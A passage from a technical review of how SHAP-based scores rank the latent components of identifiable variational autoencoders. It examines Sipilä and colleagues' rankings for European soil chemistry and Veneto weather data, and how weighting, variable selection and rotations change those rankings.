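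Researchers in sensitivity analysis, the study of how uncertainty in a model's inputs affects its outputs, have given theoretical reasons for weighting by variance. A standard measure in that field, the Sobol index, is the share of an output's variance that comes from one input or group of inputs. *Sensitivity indices for multivariate outputs* (Gamboa, Janon and colleagues, 2013) extends the index to several outputs by adding up the variance due to an input in each output and dividing by the sum of the outputs' total variances. In the first example, this gives 9.01/10.1, or 0.89, for z₁.

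Their index does not change when the outputs are rotated or all multiplied by the same number. They also prove that it is the only index unaffected by every rotation and reflection within a broad family whose weights are set by a fixed matrix. The proof centers on a model that copies each of two inputs to its own output. If the outputs have weights λ₁ and λ₂, the first input scores λ₁/(λ₁ + λ₂). Swapping the outputs changes this to λ₂/(λ₁ + λ₂), so the score stays the same only if the weights are equal.

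"Equal weights" here means something different than in Algorithm 1. Gamboa and colleagues add up the variances in their original units, so an output with a large variance counts for more. Algorithm 1 first divides each row by its own total, so all outputs count equally.

The two approaches are therefore sensitive to different changes in how someone records the same data. Suppose one researcher records x₁ and x₂ as above, a second records x₂ in units a hundred times smaller, so its values are a hundred times larger, and a third records the sum and difference of x₁ and x₂. Apart from the units, all three datasets contain the same information and have the same components. The table gives the share of z₁ under four scores, assuming independent components with equal spread.

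| Score | x₁ and x₂ | x₂ in smaller units | Sum and difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average scaled value | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Unscaled mean absolute SHAP values | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Share of total variance | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| Variance adjusted for output covariance | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Changing the units reverses the ranking by variance but does not affect the average scaled values. Recording the sum and difference does not change the share of total variance, but it moves the average scaled values from a tie to a clear lead for z₁.

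This second kind of change matters for the soil data. Converting the decoder's 17 log-ratios to the 18 element variables preserves distances, so each component has the same share of total variance in both. But a component's average scaled value generally differs between the two, so the researchers' choice to score the element variables also affects the ranking.

The last row of the table uses an index from *Sensitivity analysis for multidimensional and functional outputs* (2013). The index is Tr(Σ⁻¹C)/S, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the outputs, C is the part of Σ due to one input, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ removes both the units and the correlations between outputs, but the index cannot rank the components when the mixing function is linear and has as many components as outputs. If the components are independent with a variance of one, then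 Σ = AAᵀ, and the part due to component i is C = aᵢaᵢᵀ, where aᵢ is column i of A. The trace is then aᵢᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹aᵢ, which equals 1 for every column of an invertible matrix, so every component scores 1/S.

Variance weighting also works with Shapley values. A Shapley effect is an input's share of an output's variance, calculated with the Shapley formula. According to *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026), these effects are positive and add up to one even if the inputs are correlated, but an input with no effect on the output can still get a positive share. The conditional SHAP values in the previous section have the same drawback. *Global sensitivity analysis with aggregated Shapley effects, application to avalanche hazard assessment* extends Shapley effects to several outputs by averaging them with weights proportional to the outputs' variances. Its avalanche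 model has dependent inputs because physical constraints rule out some combinations of values.

Aggregated Shapley effects have a clearer justification than average scaled values. By the linearity axiom, summing the variance contributions over the outputs gives the Shapley values of a single game, whose payoff is the total variance a coalition explains. An analyst who wants to weight the outputs equally can keep this property by first dividing each output by its standard deviation. The payoff is then the sum of the fractions of variance explained, which doesn't depend on the outputs' units.

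### The case for equal weights

When the measurements are as varied as those in the weather study, which include temperatures, wind speed and evapotranspiration in millimetres, the strongest argument for equal weights is that the units differ. Sipilä and colleagues apply the same reasoning when they summarize that study's prediction errors. In one set of forecasts, the mean squared error was 0.06 for evapotranspiration and 175.69 for minimum humidity. The two humidity variables would have made up 90% of a simple sum of the seven variables' errors, so the researchers divided each error by the variable's variance before averaging.

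Variance is also a poor guide to which variables people want to understand. Someone who measures 18 elements in soil may be interested in all of them, including a trace element whose concentration barely changes. Equal weights are a reasonable starting point if each variable was included because somebody wanted to understand it. They are harder to defend if the variables are just whatever the instruments recorded, because measuring nearly the same thing twice then gives it double weight.

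The argument from units is weaker for the soil outputs than for the weather data, because all 18 soil outputs are log-ratios on a common scale. Their variances are therefore comparable, and a larger variance means that an element varies more relative to the others. Weighting the soil outputs by variance would be a sensible second analysis. If the two rankings agreed, the choice of weights would matter little for the leading components.

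Models that produce maps are an extreme case of overlapping outputs, because every location is an output and neighbouring locations are similar. *Multivariate sensitivity analysis for risk analysis with spatial outputs* (Rohmer, 2026) compares several ways to rank the inputs of these models. One combines variance-based indices with a principal component analysis of the maps, which replaces many similar outputs with a few uncorrelated patterns. This avoids counting each location as separate evidence, but the analyst still has to choose how to weight the patterns.

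### Reporting more than one list

An analyst can also avoid choosing weights by ranking the components separately for each output, as *XVAE-WMT* does for heart and lung sounds. A single averaged ranking would be of little use there, because the model has to reconstruct each sound on its own.

Ghahramani and Zhou (2026), in *CLAIRE*, keep even more detail. They trained an autoencoder on factory sensor data and applied SHAP to its encoder to find which sensor readings influence each latent dimension. They plot the signed SHAP values of individual observations for four selected dimensions instead of averaging absolute values. These plots can show the direction of an effect and the rare cases in which it is large. But one of their datasets has more than 500 sensor features, too many for a reader to compare separate plots for every pair of feature and dimension.

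The matrix V is a practical compromise between the full set of Shapley values and a single ranking. It omits the signs and the values for individual observations, but it shows which outputs each component contributes to. It has 35 entries for the weather data and 306 for the soil data, and Sipilä and colleagues print it in full in both papers, with the averages in the last row. If the papers also listed the variance of each decoder output, readers could recalculate the ranking with weights that suit their question.

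## Two published rankings, for European soils and Italian weather

Sipilä and colleagues used Algorithm 1 to rank latent components in two datasets. For European soils, two of the 17 components score far above the rest and nearly tie with each other. For weather in northern Italy, one of the five components has a clear lead, but loses it if the average leaves out two of the seven weather variables.

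### The soil data and the model

The soil samples come from GEMAS, a project that mapped the chemistry of agricultural soil across Europe. The dataset gives the concentrations of 18 elements in 2,108 samples. The researchers dropped one sample from the Canary Islands because it had no neighbours, which left 2,107.

The concentrations are proportions of the whole sample, so a larger share of silicon means a smaller share for everything else. Sipilä and colleagues therefore work with log-ratios. An element's log-ratio is the logarithm of its concentration minus the average logarithm for all 18 elements, so it is high if the soil is rich in that element compared with the others. The 18 log-ratios of a sample add up to zero, so any 17 determine the last one and the data have 17 dimensions.

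Their iVAE has 17 components, one for each dimension. An iVAE can have fewer, but at the time the researchers knew of no method for estimating how many it should have.

The auxiliary variable records which map square a sample came from. The squares are 10 km by 10 km in the paper's text, but the map caption describes a 100 km grid. The larger size is more plausible because, with 2,107 samples spread over Europe, two would rarely fall in the same 10 km square, and a model can't learn how much a component varies within a square from a single sample.

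### Two leading components

Using 200 background samples, Sipilä and colleagues obtained average scaled values of 0.192 and 0.189 for the first two components, about three times the even share of 0.059. The next three scored 0.094, 0.093 and 0.088. Five more scored between 0.046 and 0.060, two scored just under 0.03, and the last five scored 0.007 or less. The first five components account for 66% of the total, and the last five for 2%.

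The researchers conclude that the first two components are the most important, that the last five are essentially noise, and that fewer components would be enough to model the data. (Whether a low score justifies dropping a component is a separate question.)

The full table shows that the two leading components contribute most to different elements. The first component has the largest scaled value for eight elements: barium, chromium, iron, potassium, manganese, silicon, vanadium and zinc. The second has the largest for seven: calcium, magnesium, niobium, strontium, titanium, yttrium and zirconium. The first component's highest value is 0.404, for iron, and the second's is 0.410, for calcium. Other components have the largest value for only three elements: the fourth for aluminium, the third for phosphorus and the fifth for sodium.

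The order of the first two therefore depends on which elements the project happened to measure. For vanadium, the first component has a scaled value of 0.381 and the second has 0.081. Without vanadium, the averages over the other 17 elements are 0.181 for the first component and 0.195 for the second, so they change places. Leaving out any one of the eight elements that the first component leads has the same effect. Sipilä and colleagues don't report this check, but their table has all the numbers it requires. Both components stay well ahead of the other 15 whichever single element is left out.

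### Flatter rankings from two linear methods

Sipilä and colleagues also scored the components of two linear methods on the same soil data. Spatial blind source separation (SBSS) assumes that the relationship between measurements at two places depends only on the distance between them. Spatial nonstationary source separation (SNSS) allows that relationship to differ from region to region. Both methods calculate several matrices that summarize how the measurements vary together across the map, then find one linear transformation that makes all the matrices diagonal or nearly diagonal.

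| Average scaled values | iVAE | SBSS | SNSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 0.192 | 0.114 | 0.127 |
| Second highest | 0.189 | 0.099 | 0.095 |
| Sum of the top five | 0.656 | 0.455 | 0.426 |
| Sum of the last five | 0.023 | 0.192 | 0.186 |
| Lowest | 0.004 | 0.035 | 0.029 |

The linear rankings are much flatter. Sipilä and colleagues infer that none of the SBSS or SNSS components can be dropped without losing information. They add that flat scores make the most interesting components hard to identify, and they judge the iVAE components the easiest to interpret.

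Part of the difference comes from the form of the models. SBSS and SNSS use an invertible 17-by-17 mixing matrix. An invertible matrix has no column of zeros, so every component contributes to at least one output and none can score exactly zero. The iVAE decoder has no such constraint, so after training its output can be almost unaffected by a component.

A steep ranking is convenient but is weak evidence that a method has found the right components, because some methods, such as principal component analysis, produce steep rankings by design.

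The researchers also compared maps of the components, using the ranking to select the two highest-scoring ones from each method. The first iVAE component is low in northern Europe and high in the south. The second is high in central Europe and lower to the north and south. SBSS and SNSS each have one component that separates an area stretching from Ukraine to northern Germany, but their other plotted components show less clear patterns.

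Sipilä and colleagues conclude from these maps that iVAE found clearer structure. But the two plotted components account for 38% of the total score for iVAE, compared with 21% for SBSS and 22% for SNSS. The maps therefore omit more of what the linear methods found, some of which could also have a clear spatial pattern. The iVAE encoder also receives each sample's map square as an input, while the linear methods use locations to estimate their transformation but then calculate each component from the chemical measurements alone. Some of the clearer structure in the iVAE maps may come from that extra input.

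### What the soil study tested

The soil study has two kinds of quantitative tests, but neither checks the ranking. In the simulations, the researchers knew the true components, so they could measure how strongly the estimated components correlated with them. They could also have run Algorithm 1 on the true mixing function and compared the result with the ranking from the fitted decoder, but did not.

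The simulated data would have been a poor test of a ranking anyway. The researchers scaled the rows and columns of each mixing matrix to unit length so that no component would vanish in the mixing. If the mixing is linear and the components have equal variances, every component then accounts for the same share of the total variance, so there is little to rank. A better test would mix the components with unequal strengths and check whether the scores recover their order.

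The other test measures prediction accuracy. Kriging estimates a value at an unsampled place from measurements at nearby places, and cokriging does this for several related variables jointly. Sipilä and colleagues kriged each iVAE component separately and used the decoder to turn the results into predicted concentrations. The mean squared error was 0.1768, about 2% lower than the 0.1811 from cokriging the measurements directly. The error was 0.1792 with SNSS and 0.1819 with SBSS.

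This is modest evidence that the iVAE components are a useful representation of the data. It neither supports nor undermines their ranking, because every prediction used all 17 components, so reversing the ranking would not change the errors.

### Choosing five components for the weather data

The second ranking uses weekly measurements from weather stations in Veneto, the region around Venice, which runs from the Dolomite mountains down to a coastal plain. Sipilä and colleagues began with data from 101 stations for 2000 to 2022. They removed 11 stations and the first five and a half years to reduce missing values, then filled in the gaps in the 133 rows that were still incomplete. This left 90 stations and 892 weeks, or about 80,000 observations of seven variables. The auxiliary variable describes how close each observation is to a set of reference points in space, elevation and time.

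By this point, the researchers had two ways to choose the number of components, both using the lower bound on the log-likelihood that iVAE maximizes during training. The first is to fit the model with different numbers of components and plot the bound for each. The bound should rise quickly until the model has enough components and then level off, so the right number is at the bend in the curve.

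The second is a version of the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a standard score that rewards a model for fitting the data and penalizes it for complexity. The researchers call it uAIC:

uAIC = −2 × (lower bound) + 2R

Here R is the number of components, and the best model has the lowest uAIC. An ordinary AIC would use the log-likelihood, which is intractable for an iVAE. Since the bound is never higher than the log-likelihood, uAIC is never lower than the AIC it replaces. An extra component lowers uAIC only if it raises the bound by more than 1. This penalty is light because each extra component also adds several hundred weights to the neural networks, which uAIC does not count.

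In simulations, uAIC usually found the true number of components. The researchers generated 100 datasets for each combination of component count and number of mixing layers, where more layers make the mixing function more nonlinear. With five true components and eight observed variables, uAIC found the right number in all 100 datasets for one or three layers, and in 97 for five layers. With ten components and 15 variables, it was right in 99 datasets for one or three layers, and in 92 for five. It was never off by more than one, and most errors were one component too few.

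The simulated conditions were favourable because every dataset had an exact true number of components, whose variances changed over both space and time, as iVAE needs. Real weather may have no exact number of components, but the two methods still agreed on the Veneto data. Sipilä and colleagues fitted models with three to seven components and found both a clear bend and the lowest uAIC at five.

The researchers calculated the SHAP scores after choosing five components and training the final model, so the scores did not affect that choice. The lowest-ranked component has an average scaled value of 0.097, less than half the 0.2 it would have if all five were equal, yet both methods favoured five components over four.

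### The weather ranking

Sipilä and colleagues computed the scores with 500 randomly chosen background observations. The numbers in their component names, IC1 to IC5 (for "independent component"), do not indicate rank. The table lists the components in order of their averages. Precipitation is on a logarithmic scale.

| Variable | IC4 | IC5 | IC3 | IC2 | IC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evapotranspiration | 0.721 | 0.099 | 0.029 | 0.026 | 0.125 |
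| Maximum temperature | 0.722 | 0.115 | 0.090 | 0.036 | 0.037 |
| Minimum temperature | 0.659 | 0.069 | 0.095 | 0.029 | 0.148 |
| Maximum humidity | 0.037 | 0.284 | 0.484 | 0.026 | 0.170 |
| Minimum humidity | 0.160 | 0.386 | 0.280 | 0.045 | 0.129 |
| Precipitation | 0.190 | 0.551 | 0.214 | 0.014 | 0.031 |
| Wind speed | 0.029 | 0.028 | 0.106 | 0.798 | 0.038 |
| **Average** | 0.360 | 0.219 | 0.185 | 0.139 | 0.097 |

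IC4 comes first, followed by IC5, IC3, IC2 and IC1. The researchers write that IC4 and IC5 explain most of the observed data, but they interpret the components mainly from the individual rows, along with maps and time series.

They describe IC4 as the seasonal and elevation component. It is high in summer and in the lowlands, low in winter and in the mountains, and it dominates both temperatures and evapotranspiration (the water that soil and plants release into the air). IC3 and IC5 together account for most of the precipitation and humidity. Unlike IC3, IC5 also captures rapid oscillations over time.

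IC2 ranks only fourth, although it dominates wind speed. An analyst who kept only the top three components would retain 76% of the total score, but for wind speed those components add up to only 0.163. Sipilä and colleagues avoid this mistake by reading the wind row, and they suggest that wind may share no component with the other variables.

They call IC1 "more of a residual component" because its values are small for every variable. That label is reasonable, but IC1 is still the second-largest contributor to both evapotranspiration and minimum temperature, and it contributes more to maximum humidity than IC4 does (0.170 against 0.037).

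As in the soil study, the researchers tested predictions rather than the ranking. For stations the model had not seen, their best iVAE method had a weighted error of 0.81, compared with 1.08 for the best competing method. These predictions came from separately trained models with a different auxiliary variable, so they don't test the five components in the table either.

### Leaving out two similar variables

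IC4 ranks first because three variables have similar rows. Its scaled values are 0.721 for evapotranspiration, 0.722 for maximum temperature and 0.659 for minimum temperature, and at most 0.190 for any other variable. If the stations had recorded only one of these three variables, IC4's average would have included one large value instead of three.

The published table is enough to work out the effect. Sipilä and colleagues did not do this calculation, which keeps maximum temperature and drops the other two rows:

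| Variables in the average | IC4 | IC5 | IC3 | IC2 | IC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 0.360 | 0.219 | 0.185 | 0.139 | 0.097 |
| Without evapotranspiration and minimum temperature | 0.228 | 0.273 | 0.235 | 0.184 | 0.081 |

IC4 falls from first to third, behind IC5 and IC3, because the average now covers a different list of variables. The decoder, the components and the SHAP values are the same as before.

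The exact result depends on which of the three rows stays. Keeping minimum temperature instead also puts IC4 third. Keeping evapotranspiration puts IC4 second, with 0.227 against 0.223 for IC3. IC5 takes first place in all three cases.

This arguably treats the variables unevenly, because it removes overlap among the temperature-related variables but still counts humidity twice. A more even approach is to sort the variables into four groups (temperature and evapotranspiration, humidity, precipitation, and wind), average the rows within each group, and then average the groups. IC4 and IC5 then nearly tie at 0.255 and 0.252. IC2 rises to third with 0.219, IC3 drops to fourth with 0.193, and IC1 stays last with 0.080.

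Adding variables can have just as large an effect. Suppose the stations had also recorded three other measures of wind, such as the strongest gust of the week, and the decoder gave each the same scaled values as wind speed. IC2 would then rise from fourth place to first, with an average of about 0.34, compared with 0.26 for IC4.

None of these lists is the correct one. Someone who wants all seven variables to count equally can use the published ranking. But that ranking applies only to those seven variables, so the scores do not support the broader claim that "IC4 is the most important component of the weather in Veneto". The rows of the table are safer to quote, because leaving out one variable does not change the scaled values for another.

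### Later applications

In a 2025 follow-up, Sipilä and colleagues used the same method to choose the number of components but did not report a ranking, so the paper has no scores showing which components matter for ozone or temperature, for example. They analysed ten weather and air pollution variables from 58 stations in Athens over 1,124 days. They fitted models with five to ten components and chose nine, again using the bend in the curve and an AIC-type criterion, then moved on to forecasting.

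The XVAE-WMT method for heart and lung sounds uses SHAP scores both to describe latent dimensions and to select them for each sound. *AI-Driven Cardiorespiratory Signal Processing* (2026) reports that it works with a single microphone, whereas most conventional methods need several. According to *XVAE-WMT*, the method uses the labels "heart" and "lung" only after training, to match the groups of dimensions to the sounds.

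The decoder then turns each selection into an estimate of one sound. The method uses these estimates to calculate how much of the recording belongs to the heart and how much to the lungs at each moment and frequency. A mistake in the scores could therefore affect the separated audio itself, for instance by leaving part of a heartbeat in the lung recording.

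## When the ranking depends on the coordinates the model happened to learn

The Veneto ranking changed when two variables were removed from the average, although the components stayed the same. The ranking can also change when the variables stay the same, because two models can fit them equally well with different latent components. Some differences between the components don't affect the scores, but others can turn a clear lead into a tie.

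### Changes that do not affect the ranking

Suppose one model learns the components z₁, …, z_P, and another learns u₁ = h₁(z₁), …, u_P = h_P(z_P), where each h is an invertible function of a single component. Such a function might double a component, reverse its sign or replace it with its cube. To produce the same data, the second decoder has to undo these changes first:

g(u) = f(h₁⁻¹(u₁), …, h_P⁻¹(u_P))

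Both models have the same interventional SHAP values. To see why, take any coalition C and one background observation, whose component values are b in the first model and h(b) in the second. The first calculation runs f on the known values z_C and the background values b_rest. The second runs g on h(z_C) and h(b_rest). But g begins by inverting every h, which turns its input back into z_C and b_rest, so the outputs are equal:

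g(h(z_C), h(b_rest)) = f(z_C, b_rest)

This holds for every background observation, so it also holds for the average over them, v(C). The Shapley formula uses only these coalition values, so the SHAP values, the scaled values and their averages are the same in both models.

The proof requires each h to act on only one component. If u₁ depended on both z₁ and z₂, taking u₁ from the observation and u₂ from the background would produce a pair (z₁, z₂) that the first model's calculation never uses.

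*Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models* (Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel, 2021) proves the same result for conditional SHAP values. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (Owen and Prieur, 2016) proves it for Shapley shares of variance. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) lists a narrower version among the properties an attribution method might satisfy. Under this property, a temperature should get the same score in Celsius as in Fahrenheit.

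The background data must go through the same functions, observation by observation. Replacing the observations with an average or with cluster centres can break the equality. Suppose a component equals 0 or 2 equally often and the output is the component itself, so the average output is 1. The cubed component equals 0 or 8, with a mean of 4. A decoder run on that mean returns the cube root of 4, which is about 1.59, instead of 1. Shifting and rescaling a component is still safe, because the mean changes in the same way as the values.

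Changing the order of the components changes their labels in the ranking but not their scores. If the third component of one model is the first component of another, it has the same score in both.

### A rotation that changes the ranking

Let z₁ and z₂ be independent Gaussian components with mean zero and variance one, and let the model have three outputs:

x₁ = z₁, x₂ = 2z₁, x₃ = z₂

The first component has a scaled value of 1 for x₁ and x₂, and the second has a scaled value of 1 for x₃. Their average scaled values are 2/3 and 1/3.

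Now rotate the components by 45 degrees:

w₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2, w₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

These are also independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance one. A decoder can produce exactly the same outputs from them:

x₁ = (w₁ − w₂)/√2, x₂ = √2(w₁ − w₂), x₃ = (w₁ + w₂)/√2

In every output, the coefficients of w₁ and w₂ have the same absolute value, so all scaled values are 1/2 and the components tie. Other angles give intermediate results.

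| Rotation | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 15° | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 30° | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| 45° | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90° | 0.33 | 0.67 |

(A rotation of 90 degrees swaps the components and reverses one sign, so it only relabels the original ranking.)

All five models imply the same distribution for the data, so more data can't show which one is right. If w₁ and w₂ were the processes that produced the measurements, the tie would be correct and the clear lead would be an artefact. Weighting the outputs by variance doesn't help either, because the first component's share of the total variance falls from 5/6 to 1/2 after the 45-degree rotation.

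In general, a ranking is a property of the data only if the data determine the components up to reordering and a separate invertible transformation of each one. Otherwise, it describes the coordinates that one model happened to learn.

Principal component analysis avoids this problem because the covariance matrix of the data fixes its directions whenever the eigenvalues differ. In this example it finds the directions of z₁ and z₂, with eigenvalues of 5 and 1, so its ranking is a property of the data.

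Changing the number of components can also change the scores. Suppose an output is z₁ times w, where z₁ and w are independent and have mean zero. Each has a scaled value of 1/2. If w has the same distribution as the product of two independent zero-mean variables, a three-component model can replace w with those two variables and produce the same distribution of outputs. Each component then gets 1/3, so z₁ loses a third of its score even though its role hasn't changed. Amoukou and colleagues found a similar effect in models of observed data: when they replaced a categorical variable with several yes-or-no indicators, the SHAP values of the other inputs changed too.

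### When the data determine the components

If the mixing is linear, requiring non-Gaussian components rules out rotations like the one above. With nonlinear mixing, that requirement is not enough. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that independent components can still be mixtures of the true ones. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) explains two ways to construct such mixtures.

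One construction converts each component to its percentile and then to the matching value of a standard Gaussian, rotates the Gaussian values, and converts the results back. The new components are independent and have the original distributions, but each one mixes the original components.

The other, the Darmois construction, works directly on the measurements. The first component is the percentile of x₁. The second is the percentile of x₂ among observations with the same x₁, and each later component is the percentile of its variable among observations with the same values of all earlier variables. The resulting components are always independent, but they depend on the order in which the analyst lists the variables.

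That order can decide the ranking, as it does for two standardized Gaussian measurements, x₁ and x₂, with a correlation of 0.6. With x₁ listed first, the first component fully determines x₁, and x₂ equals 0.6x₁ plus 0.8 times an independent Gaussian. Converting those Gaussians to percentiles doesn't affect the scores, by the proof above, so the average scaled values are 0.71 for the first component and 0.29 for the second. If x₂ is listed first, the component built from x₂ scores 0.71 instead.

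iVAE excludes such solutions if the components' distributions change enough with the auxiliary variable u. Khemakhem and colleagues state the condition in terms of the parameters of those distributions. If P Gaussian components change in both mean and variance, there must be at least 2P + 1 values of u whose parameters differ in a suitable way. That means 35 values for the 17 soil components and 11 for the five weather components. If only the variances change, P + 1 values can be enough.

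A fine enough grid easily has that many map squares, but the components must also change differently across them. Suppose z₁ and z₂ both have variances of 1, 2 and 4 in three regions. They form a round cloud within each region, so rotating the pair gives components that are still independent in every region, and the ranking remains undetermined. The condition holds if z₁ has variances of 1, 2 and 1 while z₂ has variances of 1, 1 and 2.

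Changes in the mean alone are not enough to separate Gaussian components. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that rotations then remain possible, because the model can rotate the means along with the components. A seasonal mean would therefore not by itself separate IC4, the seasonal weather component, from the others; the variances have to change too.

When the conditions hold, the theorems leave undetermined only the order of the components and separate changes to each one, neither of which affects the ranking. The guarantee also requires a mixing function that never maps two different sets of component values to the same point. Training reaches the right solution only if the encoder is flexible enough to represent the true distribution of the components given the data, the optimization succeeds, and the amount of data is unlimited. Khemakhem and colleagues extended the theorem to discrete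 observations but withdrew that claim after finding an error in the proof, so analysts can't rely on the theorem when they rank components of count data.

Sipilä and colleagues (2025) relax the requirement on variances for components that depend on their own past. In their model, a component's deviation from its trend equals a coefficient times its previous deviation, plus a random shock. The model can also include earlier deviations. With Gaussian shocks, the components are identifiable up to order, scale and a constant shift if either the coefficients or the shock variances change enough over space or time. A component whose shocks have constant variance can therefore meet this condition if, for example, its value in one week predicts the next week's value well in winter but poorly in summer.

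Other researchers replace some or all of these changes with assumptions about the mixing function. *Synergy Between Sufficient Changes and Sparse Mixing Procedure for Disentangled Representation Learning* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) shows that fewer values of u are needed if some components don't affect some of the measurements. *Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (Nguyen and Fu, 2025) requires the components to influence the measurements in sufficiently different ways, but doesn't require an auxiliary variable or independent components. Its requirement can be met only with at least twice as many measurements as components. Neither the soil model nor the weather model meets that condition.

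### How well the methods recover known components

Real datasets are finite, so researchers also test recovery on simulated data with known components. The usual measure is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect match. It pairs each true component with one estimated component to maximize the total absolute correlation, then averages the absolute correlations over the pairs.

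The ranking can contain substantial errors even when the MCC is high. In the rotation example, an angle of about 18 degrees gives an MCC of 0.95, but the average scaled values are then 0.58 and 0.42, so the first component's lead has halved. At 45 degrees the lead has disappeared, and the MCC is still 0.71. The MCC can also be too strict, because replacing a component with its cube lowers the correlation without affecting the ranking.

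Sipilä and colleagues tested their spatial iVAE in six settings, each with three components, three measured variables and 5,000 locations. They repeated every setting 1,000 times with one, two and three mixing layers. The model received a grid of 400 squares rather than the true boundaries between regions.

| Setting | How the components vary over the map | Best method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Variances differ between ten regions | iVAE |
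| 2 | Means and variances differ between ten regions | iVAE |
| 3 | Spatial correlation differs between ten regions | iVAE |
| 4 | Same rules everywhere, strong spatial dependence | iVAE |
| 5 | Same rules everywhere, weak spatial dependence | SBSS, slightly |
| 6 | Variance and spatial correlation change gradually | iVAE |

iVAE did best where the theory applies. In the sixth setting, it was the only method that reliably separated the components. In the first, the linear method SNSS came close, especially when the mixing was linear, but it did much worse in the second setting, where the means also changed.

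The fourth and fifth settings are stationary, meaning the same statistical rules hold everywhere on the map, so the theory provides no guarantee. iVAE still performed best in the fourth. Sipilä and colleagues suggest that strong spatial dependence made the sample variances drift across the map, and that the model could use this variation. In the fifth setting, the means and variances were more stable, and the linear method SBSS did slightly better.

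The third setting may be another case of this kind. The researchers list it among the settings with changing variances, but the covariance function they print gives every region a variance of one. If they simulated the data from that function, iVAE again succeeded through variation in the sample that the theory doesn't cover.

These results are encouraging for smooth quantities such as temperature, but they involve only three components, whereas the soil model had to separate 17 with fewer than half as many samples.

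Sipilä and colleagues also tested a plain VAE in their study of data in space and time. They used six settings, each with five components and eight measured variables, and ran 500 trials per setting for each sample size. The plain VAE did poorly in almost every setting. It did moderately well only with linear mixing, and it failed to recover the components when the mixing was nonlinear. A ranking of a plain VAE's components therefore has little support from either theory or simulation, even if the model reconstructs the data well.

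In five of the six settings, more observations helped iVAE only a little. Its average MCC differed by no more than 0.03 between the smallest dataset (11,250 observations) and the largest (45,000). In the sixth setting, the variances changed only over time. Cutting the series from 300 time points to 75 left less time for them to change, and every method did considerably worse. A longer record that covers more varied conditions can be more useful for identifying components than more stations over the same period.

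Simulations of autoregressive components by Sipilä and colleagues show how much the choice of model matters. In one setting, the shocks had constant variance and only the coefficients changed. With nonlinear mixing, only the new autoregressive models recovered the components, while earlier versions of iVAE failed. Adding a changing trend made even the new models considerably less accurate, although the identifiability conditions still held.

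None of these simulations tests a ranking directly. They support rankings indirectly, by showing when a model is likely to find the right components.

### Comparing training runs

With real data, nobody knows the true components, but an analyst can check whether the model finds the same ones each time:

1. Train the model several times on the same data with different random seeds. Set aside runs whose lower bound on the log-likelihood is clearly worse than the others'.
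2. For each pair of runs, calculate the correlation between every component of one and every component of the other. Rank correlations are a good choice because, like the scores, they ignore any stretching of a single component.
3. Match the components one to one so that the total absolute correlation is as high as possible. Khemakhem and colleagues solve the same matching problem when they compare estimated components with true ones.
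4. Calculate the average scaled values in every run, using the same observations as background data.
5. Compare the scores of the matched components.

Comparing scores across runs is more informative than comparing ranks alone. If two components nearly tie, like the leading pair in the soil study, a swap between runs may reflect only a tiny change in their scores. It is a more serious problem if a component scores 0.30 in one run and 0.15 in another, even if it stays in first place.

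The full table of correlations is also worth checking, because a matching procedure pairs every component with another, however poor the match. If a component correlates at about 0.7 with two components from another run, it is probably a blend of them, and its score has no clear counterpart in that run.

Sometimes the components match closely but their scores differ. This may be because the decoders agree on the observed data but disagree on the unobserved combinations that interventional SHAP also uses, where training does little to constrain their output.

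Agreement between runs is necessary for trusting a ranking but not sufficient, because all the runs share the same data, network design and auxiliary variable, and so can share the same error. Changing the auxiliary variable is a useful further test. In the spatio-temporal study, Sipilä and colleagues described each observation's place and time with 13, 150 and 538 numbers. Recovery was worse with 13 numbers and nearly identical with 150 and 538. An analyst could repeat the ranking at two such resolutions and see whether the leading components keep their scores.

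Two components' individual scores also deserve less trust if the variances fitted by iVAE's auxiliary function rise and fall together, because the data then contain little information for separating the components. Sipilä and colleagues report scores from one trained model in each of their two applications, so readers can't tell how much the soil and weather rankings would vary between runs.

If two components keep blending with each other but not with the rest, the analyst can treat the pair as one player in the Shapley game, so that the two are always known or unknown together. The invariance proof still works, because h can be any invertible function of the pair, including a rotation. This also suits what Li and colleagues call subspace identification, where the data determine a group of components jointly but not individually.

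Adding the separate scores of two blended components does not give the same result as scoring the pair as one player. Suppose an output equals z₁ + z₃, where both components have the same spread, and a model can't distinguish z₁ from an unrelated component z₂. When z₁ and z₂ are not blended, z₁ and z₃ each have a scaled value of 0.50. Rotating z₁ and z₂ by 45 degrees gives each blended component 0.29, for a total of 0.59, and lowers z₃ to 0.41 although z₃ itself has not changed. If the pair counts as one player, the pair and z₃ each score 0.50 at every angle.

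## Whether a component with a score near zero can be dropped

Sipilä and colleagues call the five lowest-scoring soil components "essentially noise" and write that they explain none of the chemical elements. The low scores are evidence that the decoder hardly uses these components, but weaker evidence that they contain no information.

The full table supports the claim about the decoder. For each of the 18 elements, the last four components have the same scaled value to three decimal places, ranging from 0.002 for manganese and zinc to 0.007 for aluminium. Sampling error in Kernel SHAP should give every unused component about the same small score, so the matching values are probably sampling error rather than four equally small effects. The remaining component may have a slight effect, because its scaled value for yttrium is 0.013, compared with 0.005 for the other four.

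Even an exact score of zero would not prove that a component is safe to drop, however.

### A zero score for a component that matters

Bhattacharjee and colleagues treat a feature as safe to discard if the other features determine the output, meaning that the function has the same value at any two data points that agree on all the other features. They then give an example where SHAP fails to detect a feature that is not safe to discard. The data lie on a ring in the plane, and the function depends on feature 1, yet feature 1 has a SHAP value of zero at every point on the ring.

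This can happen because interventional SHAP combines feature values from different observations. Many of these combinations fall inside the hole of the ring or beyond its outer edge, where there are no data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose the function's values there so that the contributions of feature 1 cancel.

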